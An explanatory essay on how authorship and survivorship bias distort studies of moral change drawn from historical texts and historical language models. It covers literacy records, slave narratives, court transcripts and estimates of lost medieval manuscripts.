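# Authorship and survivorship bias in historical texts used to model moral change

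## How is moral change read from old texts, and where can bias enter?

Researchers trace how moral views changed by analysing centuries of digitised books, newspapers and court records. These texts come from a small and unusual part of humanity (authorship bias), and only some of what those people wrote still exists in a form a computer can read (survivorship bias). Both biases limit what anyone can learn about past societies from a graph of moral change or a chatbot built on old books.

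There were no opinion polls in 1850, so a student who wants to know what people then thought about slavery or women's rights might ask a chatbot, which gives a fluent answer based on patterns in nineteenth-century books. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, a test of how well language models represent the English-speaking past, worry that a user who asks "what Victorians thought about" a social problem can't easily tell an accurate answer from a caricature. They concede that their own test leans towards elite experience because it relies on published writing. A model meant to represent people picked at random from "the streets of 1850" would need a different test, which they say would be "very difficult indeed to construct". They also point out that people in 1876 disagreed with one another as much as people in 2026 do, so there was no single Victorian view.

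A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for analysis or for training a model. Moral change is any shift in moral views or practices. Moral progress is a shift for the better, so whether it has occurred depends on who is judging. A corpus can show that writers came to use the word "democracy" alongside approving words, but a monarchist of 1820 and a reader today would disagree about whether that was an improvement, and counting words can't resolve their disagreement. A population-level claim, which is what the student asked for, is about what people in a past society thought. The answer the student got was a summary of what the surviving texts say.

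### Three ways to get morality out of text

The simplest method counts words. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists virtue words and vice words for each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity). *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (2016) gives "safe" and "shield" as virtue words for care, and "kill" and "ravage" as vice words. An 1850 pamphlet on plantation life that keeps using "kill" would score high on harm. A later version of the dictionary, described in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), replaces the yes-or-no lists with weights, giving each of its 3,270 words five scores between 0 and 1. "Suffer" scores 0.32 for care because annotators looking for care in news articles highlighted the word 32% of the times they saw it. To score a document, the program adds up the scores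 of its words. The annotators were present-day internet users, so the weights reflect what "suffer" suggests to them.

Another method measures distances between words. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word based on the words that appear near it in a corpus. Words used in similar contexts get similar lists, so a researcher can treat each word as a point in space. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings for every decade from 1800 to the 1990s, built from about 850 billion words of Google Books. They averaged the positions of the dictionary's virtue words, did the same for its vice words, and measured how far a word such as "slavery" lay from each average. The probability that a word belongs to a class is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance to that class's average. For example, if "slavery"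 were 1.0 from the vice average and 1.5 from the virtue average, it would have a 62% probability of being classed as vice. In the actual results, the word starts near the border between virtue and vice in the early 1800s and drifts into vice over two centuries, with a drop around the American Civil War.

Xie and colleagues present the moral sentiment they measure in books as that "of the public". In support, they note that books convey moral views to the public very effectively, citing *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 anti-slavery novel. That is evidence that books shape opinion, but it doesn't establish that they record the opinions of people who never wrote one. Their checks on the method are reasonable but limited. With embeddings from the 1990s, it sorted the dictionary's own words into virtue and vice correctly 90% of the time. Its scores for eight topics also visibly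 matched a 2013 survey across 40 countries, but no such survey exists for 1850.

The newest method is to put questions to a historical language model. A language model is a program that uses patterns learned from a training corpus to compute which words are likely to come next in a text. A historical one learns those patterns, wholly or in a last round of training, from text written before a chosen date or within a chosen period. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) questioned talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1931. One item came from a 1936 Gallup poll about married women who take paid work although their husbands can support them. The researchers rewrote the poll question as a statement that such a woman's taking a job "is \_, because \_", and the model filled the blanks with a verdict and a reason. They drew many completions for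 each item and favoured the most common verdict. This gave the study's participants a fixed answer to guess, but it also means that a 60 to 40 split among completions would look like a single opinion.

Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* for training models on old text alone, because an ordinary chatbot has hindsight that no prompt fully removes. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) also raises the worry that later knowledge and norms leak into simulated pasts, but warns that training a new model for every period could cost more than historians can afford. Göttlich and colleagues hope that models trained on old text will let researchers extend measures of attitudes back to centuries without polls. Excluding text written after a cut-off date does remove much of the hindsight, but it does not correct for who wrote the books.

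People change their views of the past after using these models. In the experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 adults in the United States and Britain rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. After a session with talkie, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66. In the control group, which used a current chatbot, it fell from 5.54 to 5.39. The participants had treated evidence about text as evidence about people. The researchers reject that inference and describe the model as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved".

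### From a population to a training set

The selection chain is the series of steps that leads from everyone alive in a given year to the file a computer reads, with something lost at each step.

1. From the population to the writers. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so the people with the most at stake in the student's question left few pages of their own.
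2. From writing to published or recorded texts. A housemaid's letter to a sister rarely found a printer. Court reporters sometimes took down the words of people who wrote nothing, but only of those who ended up in court.
3. From texts to surviving copies. Most losses are dull ones, such as damp, fire and house clearances. Some are deliberate: Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, open with a photograph of the Nazi book burning of May 1933.
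4. From surviving copies to library holdings. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, drew 97.68% of their training text from books in Harvard Library's collections. A pamphlet that Harvard never acquired had almost no other way in. Their separate pamphlet collection supplied about 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 54 billion.
5. From holdings to scans. Letters in a county archive may wait decades for a scanner while printed books in large libraries go first. Polay and colleagues object that talkie's corpus came from easily available digitised collections, in which white, male, elite voices dominate.
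6. From scans to readable text. Optical character recognition (OCR), the conversion of page images into machine-readable text, turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4" on a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) reproduce in *Introducing talkie*. In their tests, a model that learned from raw OCR text reached only 30% of the performance that the same computing effort achieved with human transcriptions. Simple cleaning brought the figure to about 70%.
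7. From readable text to the training set. Levine and colleagues kept mainly to English because they are native speakers and wanted to be able to check the sources. Luo and colleagues threw out fragments with too many capitals or symbols. They did include the proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, where ordinary people's speech survives, but these make up 0.07% of the corpus.

The losses are systematic. Older OCR systems, for example, work best on clean scans with simple layouts, which favours well-printed books over crowded newspaper pages. Small disadvantages also compound across the steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose a merchant's opinion has an 80% chance of getting through each of the seven steps and a labourer's has a 60% chance. About 21% of the merchants' opinions would reach the training set, against 2.8% of the labourers', a ratio of more than seven to one.

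In *The Presence of Absence*, a historian's account of two and a half years of working with chatbots, Waddington (2026) writes, "Training data is an archive." Historians have long asked who filled an archive and who kept it. The same questions apply to a training set, along with questions about scanning, OCR and filtering.

### Two biases, and errors that are neither

Authorship bias is the difference between the people who wrote the texts in a corpus and the population whose views are being studied. Survivorship bias is the error of treating the surviving texts as typical of everything people wrote.

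Authorship bias and survivorship bias can occur separately. If every page written in 1850 had survived, there would be no survivorship bias, but the enslaved people whom the law had kept from writing would still be missing. If every adult in a town kept a diary and the heirs burned the embarrassing ones, the authors would match the population exactly, but a historian who took the remaining diaries as typical would think the town more respectable than it was. In real corpora, the two biases compound each other. For example, if libraries kept men's books more readily than women's, survival widened an existing gap in authorship.

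Measurement errors arise even when all the right texts are present. The method of Xie and colleagues finds the word "gay" morally irrelevant until the modern day, but, as they note, the word came to denote homosexuality only in the 1930s. Anyone who read the curve as a history of attitudes to homosexuality would conclude that the Victorians had no moral opinion on it, at a time when English law still made sodomy a capital offence. Similarly, "suffer" means "allow" in the King James Bible's "suffer little children to come unto me", but the weighted dictionary would still add 0.32 to the care score.

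Language models add their own measurement errors. When Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, the response cited an entry in Goebbels' diary that proved to be real. In a later session, the response was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. A more representative archive would not have prevented this error, because the diary had not changed between sessions.

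### A wrong level and a wrong trend

All these errors can distort a result in two ways. They can misstate the level of a moral view in a single year, as when a corpus suggests that 70% of a society opposed slavery when 50% did. They can also misstate the trend, meaning the direction or speed of change. A study of moral change can still be useful if the level is wrong, as long as the trend is right.

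Write p for the true share of the population that opposed slavery in some year, m for the share that the corpus suggests, and b for the difference, so that m = p + b. Between an earlier year 1 and a later year 2, the corpus then shows a change of

m₂ − m₁ = (p₂ − p₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

If the bias is the same in both years, the last bracket is zero and the trend comes out right, however wrong the two levels are. If the bias moves, its movement passes straight into the trend. Suppose opposition really rose from 30% to 50%:

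| Bias in the corpus | 1800 | 1850 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| Steady at 20 points | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Grows from 10 to 30 points | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Shrinks from 30 points to none | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

In the last row, a society that is turning against slavery appears to be growing more favourable to it. The argument that the bias cancels out because old texts have always come from an elite therefore works only if the gap between the elite's views and everyone else's stayed the same throughout. That is a strong assumption for a fifty-year period in which schooling, the price of print and library practices were all changing.

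Measurement error can also vary with the age of the text. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a strong text classifier falls steadily as the language becomes more archaic. It also cites earlier work in which models with a precision above 90 or even 95% still produced enough bias to flip the sign of a result. High overall accuracy is therefore little reassurance if the mistakes are concentrated in the early decades.

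The clearest demonstration comes from weather. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested whether six language models could recover a climate signal from centuries of German texts. The texts did contain the signal, and a general-purpose model given a few examples matched the best word-based method on correlation. But all six models produced estimates of the past that were too warm, by an amount that varied with the era, and the correlation did not show this error. Some of the drift may come from changes in vocabulary, since what counted as a severe frost could have shifted between 1550 and 1950. Climate researchers can check such estimates against tree rings and thermometer readings, while a historian studying opinion on slavery in 1850 mostly has other texts to check against.

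## Who wrote the texts, and who did not?

In 1820, about one in ten people over the age of 15 could read, according to Our World in Data (2024). The rest could leave written texts only by dictating them to someone else.

Most people who could write also had little chance of getting into print. Tony Fairman, who studied the writing of England's lower classes, estimated that 70% of people in some parts of early nineteenth-century England could not write. Of those who could, he thought, fewer than 5% wrote anything close enough to the English taught in schools to have a chance of being printed. Hellog's post on literacy in the period, *後期近代英語期の識字率* (2017), quotes both figures. Together they imply that in those places at most 2 people in 100 could have written something that ended up in a corpus of printed books.

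### Counting signatures

Nobody surveyed literacy in seventeenth-century England, so historians count signatures. In the 1970s David Cressy counted how many court witnesses signed their statements with their name and how many made a mark, usually a cross. Children learned to read before they learned to write, so Cressy assumed that anyone who could sign could also read. Hailwood reports in *‘The Rabble that Cannot Read’?* that about 30% of men and 10% of women signed their name. Almost every gentleman signed, as did around 60% of tradesmen and yeomen (the richer farmers), but only 15 to 20% of labourers and poorer farmers did.

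Marriage registers cover more people, because rich and poor couples alike had to sign or make a mark. England's Registrar General published the first national count in 1839. Vincent (2009), in *The End of Literacy*, reports that 60% of men and nearly 50% of women signed their names. About one in five unskilled labourers could sign, compared with almost all skilled artisans. Houston (2011), in *Literacy*, gives comparable figures for Amsterdam, and Smith, in *Literacy in West Sussex*, does so for the cathedral city of Chichester.

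| Place and period | Who signed | Men | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 17th century | Court witnesses | about 30% | about 10% | Hailwood |
| Amsterdam, 1680 | Grooms and brides | 70% | 44% | Houston |
| Amsterdam, 1780 | Grooms and brides | 85% | 64% | Houston |
| Chichester, 1780s | Grooms and brides | 76% | 56% | Smith |
| Chichester, 1790s | Grooms and brides | 66% | 45% | Smith |
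| England and Wales, about 1840 | Grooms and brides | 60% | nearly 50% | Vincent |

The Chichester figures do show a fall, and Houston describes similar falls in some early industrial towns of Britain and the southern Low Countries, where the population outgrew the schools and employers wanted children at work. Progress also varied widely between groups. In northern England, illiteracy among the gentry dropped from about 30% in 1530 to almost nothing by 1600, while among day labourers it stayed well above 90%.

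The differences between countries were just as large. Around 1800, the share of men who could sign their names was over 60% in north-western Europe, below 20% in parts of Italy and under 10% in eastern Europe, according to estimates by Jaime Reis that A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen cite. In Portugal, most people were illiterate until the 1940s. A corpus of "European" books from 1800 therefore covers some countries far better than others.

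The available long-run literacy curves are too rough to help much in correcting a corpus by giving more weight to groups that wrote less. Our World in Data's *Historical literacy in England, by sex* joins figures for church-court witnesses from the diocese of Norwich to figures for court witnesses from the north of England, and then to figures from marriage registers. Its compilers warn that the figures don't represent the nation.

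The problem is worse for much of Europe before 1800, where Our World in Data's *Literacy rate* relies on estimates that Buringh and van Zanden derived from the number of books produced. They calculated book purchases per head and converted these into literacy rates using book prices and an assumed price elasticity of 1.4, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1.4%. This is a sensible method where no surveys exist, but anyone who used the estimates to correct a corpus of books would be relying on data about book production to do so.

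### What a signature misses

Signatures understate how many people could read. Poor children often left school at seven or eight, just when writing lessons began, so many adults who signed with a cross could read. Houston suggests that in eighteenth-century Italy and France two or three women may have been able to read for every one who could write. In Scandinavia, where the Lutheran clergy tested their parishioners' reading directly, a third of adults could read set religious texts in the mid-seventeenth century, and more than four in five could a century later, though some were probably reciting from memory.

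Counting signatures also misses differences in people's skill with a pen. Hailwood (2023), in *The Rabble that Can Write*, sorts the ways people signed documents into nine kinds, including full signatures, initials, drawings of tools and scrawls. Only 2% were scrawls, so most people had held a pen before. Some had learned only a few letters. David Webber, a Somerset thatcher, wrote "DW" on twelve slips of paper and had them mixed into a haystack that someone was stealing from. After the next theft, three of the slips turned up on a neighbour's ground, where horses were eating the hay. Cressy's method would count a man who signed with initials like these as illiterate.

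People who could not read could also get help from a literate relative. On average, a quarter of the people who married in England and Wales between 1839 and 1914 could not sign their names. But Vincent finds that at fourteen weddings in fifteen, the bride, the groom or at least one of their two witnesses could. Most labouring families therefore knew someone who could read them a newspaper.

All this adds far more to the audience for print than to the number of authors. It supports Xie and colleagues' argument that books carried moral views to the public, since a novel could reach people who never held a copy. But those people still left no written record of what they thought of the novel. Composing a text took years of practice, and someone who could sign a register might not be able to do it.

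An English-language corpus meant to represent Britain and Ireland also leaves out most of what Welsh and Irish speakers had to say, however well they wrote. Seven in ten people in Wales spoke only Welsh in 1800, and about three-quarters of people in the western counties of Ireland spoke Irish.

### Women's share of published fiction

The share of fiction titles written by women fell from roughly half around 1850 to roughly a quarter around 1950, even as more women learned to write, and then rose steeply. These figures come from *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018), which analysed 104,000 works, nearly all from between 1780 and 2007. Most of the works came from HathiTrust, a digital library of scans from university and research libraries. A program inferred each author's gender from the name, using US census records.

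The researchers suspected an error at first. University libraries might have preferred novels by men, and a program that infers gender from names can misclassify authors who used pseudonyms. So they took four years of *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine that recorded American books from 1873 onwards, and assigned the authors' genders by hand. This was a demanding check because only 56% of the fiction they sampled there was in the HathiTrust digital library. The decline was, if anything, steeper in this sample. Bestseller lists also showed a broad decline from the first half of the twentieth century to 1950–1970.

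This is good evidence that the decline happened and that library purchasing didn't create it. It is weaker evidence of the decline's exact size, because the hand-counted samples are small and have wide margins of error. The listings start in 1873, so they can't confirm the first two decades of the decline.

The cause of the decline is less clear. In *Edging Women Out*, which covers the Victorian part of it, Gaye Tuchman and Nina Fortin argue that women dominated the novel while it was a low-status trade and that men moved in once it brought money and prestige. They also blame reviewers and publishers' contracts. Ellen Miller Casey studied the reviews in *The Athenaeum*, a leading periodical, and found little sign of men steadily edging women out. Women may instead have left fiction because other work, including other kinds of writing, had opened up to them. Outside fiction, women's share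 of books grew enormously over the long run, with a brief pause in the mid-twentieth century.

Underwood, Bamman and Lee think men's arrival and women's new opportunities are both plausible explanations for the period up to about 1940. After that, women's shares of fiction and non-fiction fell and then rose together, which points to broader attitudes about women and work.

Between 1850 and 1950, women's share of authors falls in collections of novels but rises in collections of other writing, so an older corpus is not necessarily more male. If a researcher mixes the two in proportions that vary by decade, the corpus's gender balance will shift for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions, which can produce a false moral trend.

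The same study shows how to check for this. In books by men, only a quarter to a third of the words describing characters are about women, while in books by women the split is much closer to even. So when women's share of authorship falls, the average attention to women in fiction falls too, even if no individual author writes differently. This is a composition effect, a change in a corpus average caused by a change in whose texts the corpus contains. But when the researchers looked at male and female authors separately, they found that women were becoming less prominent as characters even in books by women. That part of the decline is within-group change, a change in what the same kind of author writes over time.

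They also trained models to guess a character's gender from about 54 words connected with that character, leaving out giveaways such as "girlhood". Accuracy fell from about 76% in the mid-nineteenth century to about 66% by the early twenty-first, so writers were describing men and women in increasingly similar terms. The loss of female authors can't explain this, because male authors drew the sharper contrast between the sexes, and a larger share of men should have made guessing easier. The change in authorship therefore hid part of the trend.

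### Formerly enslaved Americans

A student who wants to know what people in 1850 thought about slavery will find very little written by enslaved people. Nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860, but *North American Slave Narratives, Beginnings to 1920*, a collection from the University of North Carolina, holds 230 texts. These include every known published slave narrative and many biographies written by other people.

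A few men wrote much of the text in the narratives. Cultural Front (2016), a blog on African American literature, counted about 1.2 million words in 33 of them. Five from the 1850s, by Frederick Douglass, Solomon Northup and three other men, contain more words than sixteen from the 1840s combined. All 33 would make up only 0.002 to 0.003 per cent of the 54 billion tokens in the Harvard-based corpus of Luo and colleagues.

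Most of these authors who published before the Civil War were also unusual in having escaped to the North, and they wrote to persuade white readers. According to Documenting the American South, the archive that hosts the collection, their books generally opened with a preface by a white author and often closed with letters from white people vouching for the writer's character. Most narratives by women appeared only after 1865.

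The largest body of testimony came much later. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a government scheme that employed jobless writers during the Depression, sent interviewers to people who had been enslaved. About 2,300 of the interviews reached Washington, according to the Library of Congress's *The WPA and the Slave Narrative Collection*. Researchers later found more in state archives, and Mississippi History Now's *WPA Slave Narratives* puts the total at 3,500. Norman Yetman, who edited a selection of the interviews, calculates that the project produced more than a third of all known accounts by formerly enslaved people.

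The interviewers did not try to find a representative sample. They reached around 2% of the survivors, mostly people who lived near the project's offices. Those interviewed were overwhelmingly urban, at a time when most Black Americans over 85 lived in the countryside. Their average age was 85, so most had known slavery only as children. *Appendix I* to the collection shows that the number of interviews per state ranged from 3 in Kansas to 677 in Arkansas, where one woman, Irene Robertson, conducted 286, about an eighth of the whole collection.

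Once Washington took charge of the project, almost all the interviewers were white, and some came from families that had owned slaves. The historian John Blassingame refused to use the interviews in *The Slave Community*, his 1972 study of plantation life. He feared they would lead to "a simplistic and distorted view of the plantation as a paternalistic institution", a judgement that the Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* quotes alongside figures that bear him out. Paul Escott compared these interviews, together with earlier ones from Fisk University, by the race of the interviewer:

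| Answer | White interviewer | Black interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Food under slavery was good | 72% | 46% |
| Unfavourable view of former master | 26% | 39% |

Differences between the two projects could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. Martin Johnson, who had been enslaved, told an interviewer that "Lots of old slaves closes the door before they tell the truth". The Activist History Review (2020) singles out the interviews with Susan Hamlin and Susan Hamilton, very probably the same woman in Charleston, for what they reveal about the interviewers. She described a good master to a white interviewer, but told a Black interviewer about whippings and a bride whom the owner sold the morning after her wedding.

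Others were less direct. Josephine Anderson told ghost stories to a white interviewer in Florida, and the historian Catherine Stewart reads them as veiled comments on the danger of having him in the house. Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016) leaves open whether the stories were simply folklore. If Stewart is right, a program that scores moral words would miss their meaning.

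Officials then filtered the interviews. The project interviewed about 450 people in Mississippi, but the national collection holds only 26 narratives from the state. State officials broke the project's rules by keeping some accounts from Washington because the speakers had been so blunt about cruelty. Researchers found thousands of pages of these accounts in the state archives in the 1970s.

Taking the collection at face value has led people to unsound conclusions. In the 1990s, members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans taught a community college course in North Carolina in which they claimed, on the basis of these interviews, that "70 percent of slaves were satisfied with their lives in captivity". The claim is about the whole enslaved population, but it rests on what elderly, poor and often frightened people told white visitors under segregation.

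The Library of Congress still argues that trying to understand slavery without the interviews would be a bigger mistake than using them, and I think most historians would now agree.

Herman Lantz found no sign that the interviewer's race affected what people reported about family relationships, so the distortion depends on the question asked. It is worst for judgements on slavery and on masters, which are what a study of moral change would want. Blassingame did not object to Black testimony in general. In *Slave Testimony* (1977), he collected two centuries of letters, speeches, interviews and autobiographies, and argued that scholars who want to know the "secret thoughts of slaves" have to study such testimony.

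### Words that other people wrote down

The 1930s interviews are an example of mediated speech, in which someone else writes down the words of people who wrote little or nothing themselves. Few of the interviewers had recording equipment. They rebuilt the conversations from notes or memory and spelled the answers in a crude stage dialect. Editors in the project often cut the interviewers' remarks, which made a conversation look like one person's testimony. NCpedia, North Carolina's online encyclopedia, points out that the questions are missing too. A reader can't tell whether someone brought up a kind master unprompted or was answering a question about kind masters.

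For centuries, clerks had put witnesses' testimony into the court's phrasing. Frances Coward, a Somerset widow, told a court in 1680 that the initials "F C" on a will were her own, although she could not read or write. In the passage that Hailwood quotes, the clerk has her confirm "this deponent's own handwriting as she verily believeth". Word counts and embeddings applied to this record would analyze the court's phrasing of a fact she supplied.

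The best-known English example is the *Proceedings of the Old Bailey*, published from 1674 to 1913, which covers almost 200,000 trials at London's main criminal court. It quotes servants, porters and pickpockets at greater length than almost any other printed source of the period. But shorthand reporters took down the words, and publishers with limited space decided what to print. The publishers tended to shorten the defence. They also often left out the lawyers' questions and ran the answers together, so a reply to a hostile question can read like a voluntary statement.

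The court also decided what witnesses talked about. A maid who gave evidence about a stolen watch had to say where she last saw it, but nobody asked her whether a thief deserved to hang. Words such as "feloniously" came from the formal charge. A program that scored these trials for moral vocabulary would therefore attribute some of the law's language to the London poor. The *Proceedings* are an excellent source for everyday speech and habits, but anyone using them to study moral opinion has to separate the witness's words from those of the lawyer and the reporter.

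In colonised societies, the writer often wanted to change the people whose words he recorded. The Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún spent decades in sixteenth-century Mexico gathering accounts of Nahua religion and customs. Nahua elders supplied much of the information, and Nahua scholars wrote it down in their own language, which makes the work far richer than most missionary reports. But Sahagún set the questions, and he wanted the answers partly so that priests could recognise and stamp out the old religion.

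Conquest could also destroy a people's writing system. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, uses a database of 300 writing systems and reports that the Spanish Empire destroyed half of those it encountered. A count of scripts doesn't include how many people used each one or what they wrote, but it does show that illiteracy is only one reason colonised people are missing from a corpus.

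### How far other sources widen the record

Printed books make the past look more exclusive than it was. Petitions and court statements from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries include villagers, some of whom could only make a mark. In 1646, for example, Robert Dowse's neighbours in Wiltshire petitioned for him to be licensed to run an alehouse, and one widow marked a cross beside her neighbours' signatures. *Working Literacies*, a dissertation on working women in the period, uses petitions about their working conditions along with ballads and cheap printed booklets. Such petitions are evidence of what people thought was fair in a local dispute. They contain much less about slavery or women's rights, because people petitioned for things a magistrate could grant.

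Ballads and wills need more care. Ballads show what printers expected people to buy and sing, and the singers seldom wrote them. Wills come from people with property to leave, which excludes many of the poor and, in England until the late nineteenth century, most married women. Scribes often chose a will's pious opening lines.

From the eighteenth century onwards, letters add more people to the written record. Houston finds that letter-writing became common among the middle and upper classes of north-western Europe. In England, poor people also wrote to parish officials to ask for relief, especially in the decades before the Poor Law changed in 1834. Cheap national postage arrived in 1840. Paupers' letters are about the closest surviving examples of the unschooled writing that Fairman thought no printer would print, though the people who wrote them had good reason to present themselves as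 deserving.

Authorship widened most among working men in the 1830s and 1840s. The government had taxed newspapers to keep political journalism out of poor people's hands, and its prosecutions of radical printers mostly won them support. It cut the tax to a penny in 1836. The Chartists, a mass movement for working men's right to vote, then petitioned Parliament in 1839 with well over a million signatures and in 1842 with around three million. Few earlier sources record the political views of so many ordinary people. Even so, each signature shows agreement with a text that a few activists drafted. Farm labourers and women also wrote much less of the radical press than urban artisans did.

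Historians who work in archives know these letters, wills and local petitions well. But most of them exist only in handwriting, so a researcher who counts words in printed books will never see them.

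## Which texts survived, and which of those were scanned?

*Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates that about a third of the tales of knights and heroes that medieval Europeans wrote down in six languages have disappeared completely, along with roughly nine in ten of the manuscripts. Nobody has a list of the missing tales, so the researchers used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey of a forest has missed.

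### Estimating lost works from surviving ones

In this method, a work is a story, such as *Beowulf*, and a copy is a handwritten manuscript that contains it. A work is lost when no copies remain. Fragments count as copies, including strips of old parchment that bookbinders used to strengthen spines and part of an Old Norse collection that was used to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

A birdwatcher who sees many species exactly once has probably missed several others. Similarly, if many stories survive in exactly one copy, others have probably dropped to none. A formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this idea into a number. If f₁ is the number of works that survive in one copy and f₂ is the number that survive in two, then

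lost works ≈ f₁² / (2 × f₂).

Suppose scholars know 100 works, 40 of them from one copy and 20 from two. The estimate is 40² / (2 × 20) = 40 lost works, so there were once about 140 and 71% of them survive. If only 10 works survived in two copies, the estimate would double to 80. (The full formula includes a correction for sample size, which makes almost no difference here.)

The Chao1 formula is exact when every work has the same average number of surviving copies, m, and chance alone decides which copies survive. For N such works, the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, gives Ne^(−m) works with no surviving copies, Nme^(−m) with one, and Nm²e^(−m)/2 with two. The square of the number with one copy, divided by twice the number with two, equals Ne^(−m), the number with none. Real works differ in their chances of survival, since some romances circulated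 in hundreds of copies and others in three or four. These differences push the true number of lost works above the formula's result, so Chao1 gives a minimum.

Kestemont and colleagues obtained these results, with confidence intervals in brackets:

| Language | Works known | From one copy | From two copies | Works surviving | Manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49% (34–67%) | 7.5% |
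| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 39% (23–57%) | 4.9% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 54% (43–64%) | 5.4% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79% (65–92%) | 14.5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77% (63–91%) | 16.9% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81% (70–91%) | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68% (63–74%) | 9.0% |

The intervals are wide, especially for English. The English figure also depends on what counts as English literature. Including French stories written in England after the Norman Conquest raised the survival rate from 39% to 52%. Irish and Icelandic stories survived well partly because their copies were spread fairly evenly across works. French scribes concentrated on a few favourites, leaving many other works with so few copies that a single fire could destroy them.

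The method requires that scholars assign copies to works correctly and that copies turn up independently. It doesn't require every copy to have had the same chance of survival. Its results can be checked against an older approach, in which historians compared medieval library catalogues with today's holdings and estimated that about 7% of ordinary manuscripts survive, and about 20% of expensive ones. The method's overall estimate of 9% is within that range, although the catalogues come from well-protected libraries and often omit cheap books.

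The main limitation of Chao1 for studying moral change is that it estimates how many works were lost, but not what was in them. The 40 lost works in the example could have been more pious or more bawdy than the 100 survivors. Kestemont and colleagues also left out saints' lives, allegories and animal fables, so their figures can't show whether religious stories outlived secular ones. A researcher could at least compare works that survive in one copy with works that survive in many. If the rare works had a different moral outlook, the lost ones probably did too.

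### Five centuries of copying and loss

Chao1 treats all surviving manuscripts as a single sample, whatever their age. But scribes kept making copies for centuries while damp, fire and bookbinders destroyed older ones. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated this process for French chivalric stories. Each story starts as a single manuscript. Every three months, each existing manuscript has a small chance of producing a copy and a smaller chance of perishing. Copying stops after 250 years, roughly when printing took over, but losses continue for another 250. The researchers tried many combinations of copying and loss rates to find those that produced realistic numbers and ages of surviving manuscripts.

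In the best-fitting simulations, an average manuscript is copied twice in its lifetime, and half of all manuscripts are lost within 40 to 60 years. Between 40 and 50% of the stories survive, but only about 1% of the manuscripts do. The manuscript estimate is less settled than the story estimate. Popular Science's *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time*, reporting on the 2026 journal version, puts manuscript losses at over 95%, close to what Kestemont and colleagues found for French.

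When Camps and colleagues applied Chao1 to their simulated survivors, it overstated the survival of works by a factor of two. The error on real data could be smaller, because Chao1 is sensitive to how copies are distributed among works, and real French literature includes a few works with very many copies, which the simulation doesn't reproduce.

Half of the stories that died out did so within about 30 years, so a story's survival depended heavily on its first readers. If they disliked its morals, they had little reason to pay for another copy. The simulation can't show whether this happened, because it gives every story the same chances.

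The surviving text is often not the original. In the best-fitting simulations, two rounds of copying typically separate the author's manuscript from the latest common ancestor of the surviving copies. Scribes changed texts by accident, and sometimes on purpose to suit a new audience, so a researcher who scores the moral vocabulary of a twelfth-century romance may be scoring a thirteenth-century revision.

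Chance alone also doesn't explain the ages of the surviving manuscripts. Under one version of the model, a manuscript from 1450 would be 15 times more likely to survive than one from 1300, yet many from around 1300 survive. Godreau, Moins and colleagues, in *Why Do Older Books Survive (Sometimes)?*, suggest that medieval scribes made two kinds of book: plain working books, which people used and copied until they fell apart, and fine, decorated ones, which wealthy collectors kept on their shelves. Fine books make up a large majority of the surviving manuscripts of French epics.

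Their first test is crude because it assumes that every surviving book was a fine one and that no fine book was lost. But the idea fits the catalogue evidence that expensive manuscripts survived about three times as often as ordinary ones. If it is right, the record of these stories over-represents what rich people ordered. It is not known whether it also over-represents particular moral views. Researchers on the École nationale des chartes' *LostMa* project are still investigating how far survival departed from chance, and why.

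### Cheap print and its collectors

Printing made texts much more likely to survive. Most books published in the nineteenth century still exist somewhere, because publishers printed hundreds or thousands of copies and the law required them to send copies of new books to certain libraries. Losses were heaviest among cheap print, such as ballads, almanacs, handbills and schoolbooks, which people used until they fell apart.

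*The New England Primer* taught generations of American children to read with rhymes about sin and death, and few texts did more to shape children's moral vocabulary. Printers sold it from about 1690, but the oldest surviving copy dates from 1727, partly because the book was so popular that children wore out the early copies.

Libraries made these losses worse. Thomas Bodley, who founded Oxford University's main library, told his librarian in 1612 to keep out almanacs, plays and other "baggage books". He seems to have worried more about the library's dignity than about readers' morals. Either way, the cheapest texts had the fewest institutions preserving them.

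Much of what survives once belonged to a few collectors. Samuel Pepys, the diarist, kept about 1,800 ballads and sorted them under headings such as devotion and morality, love, and drinking. His collection can show which subjects ballads covered, but it is a poor guide to how common each one was, because nobody knows what he passed over.

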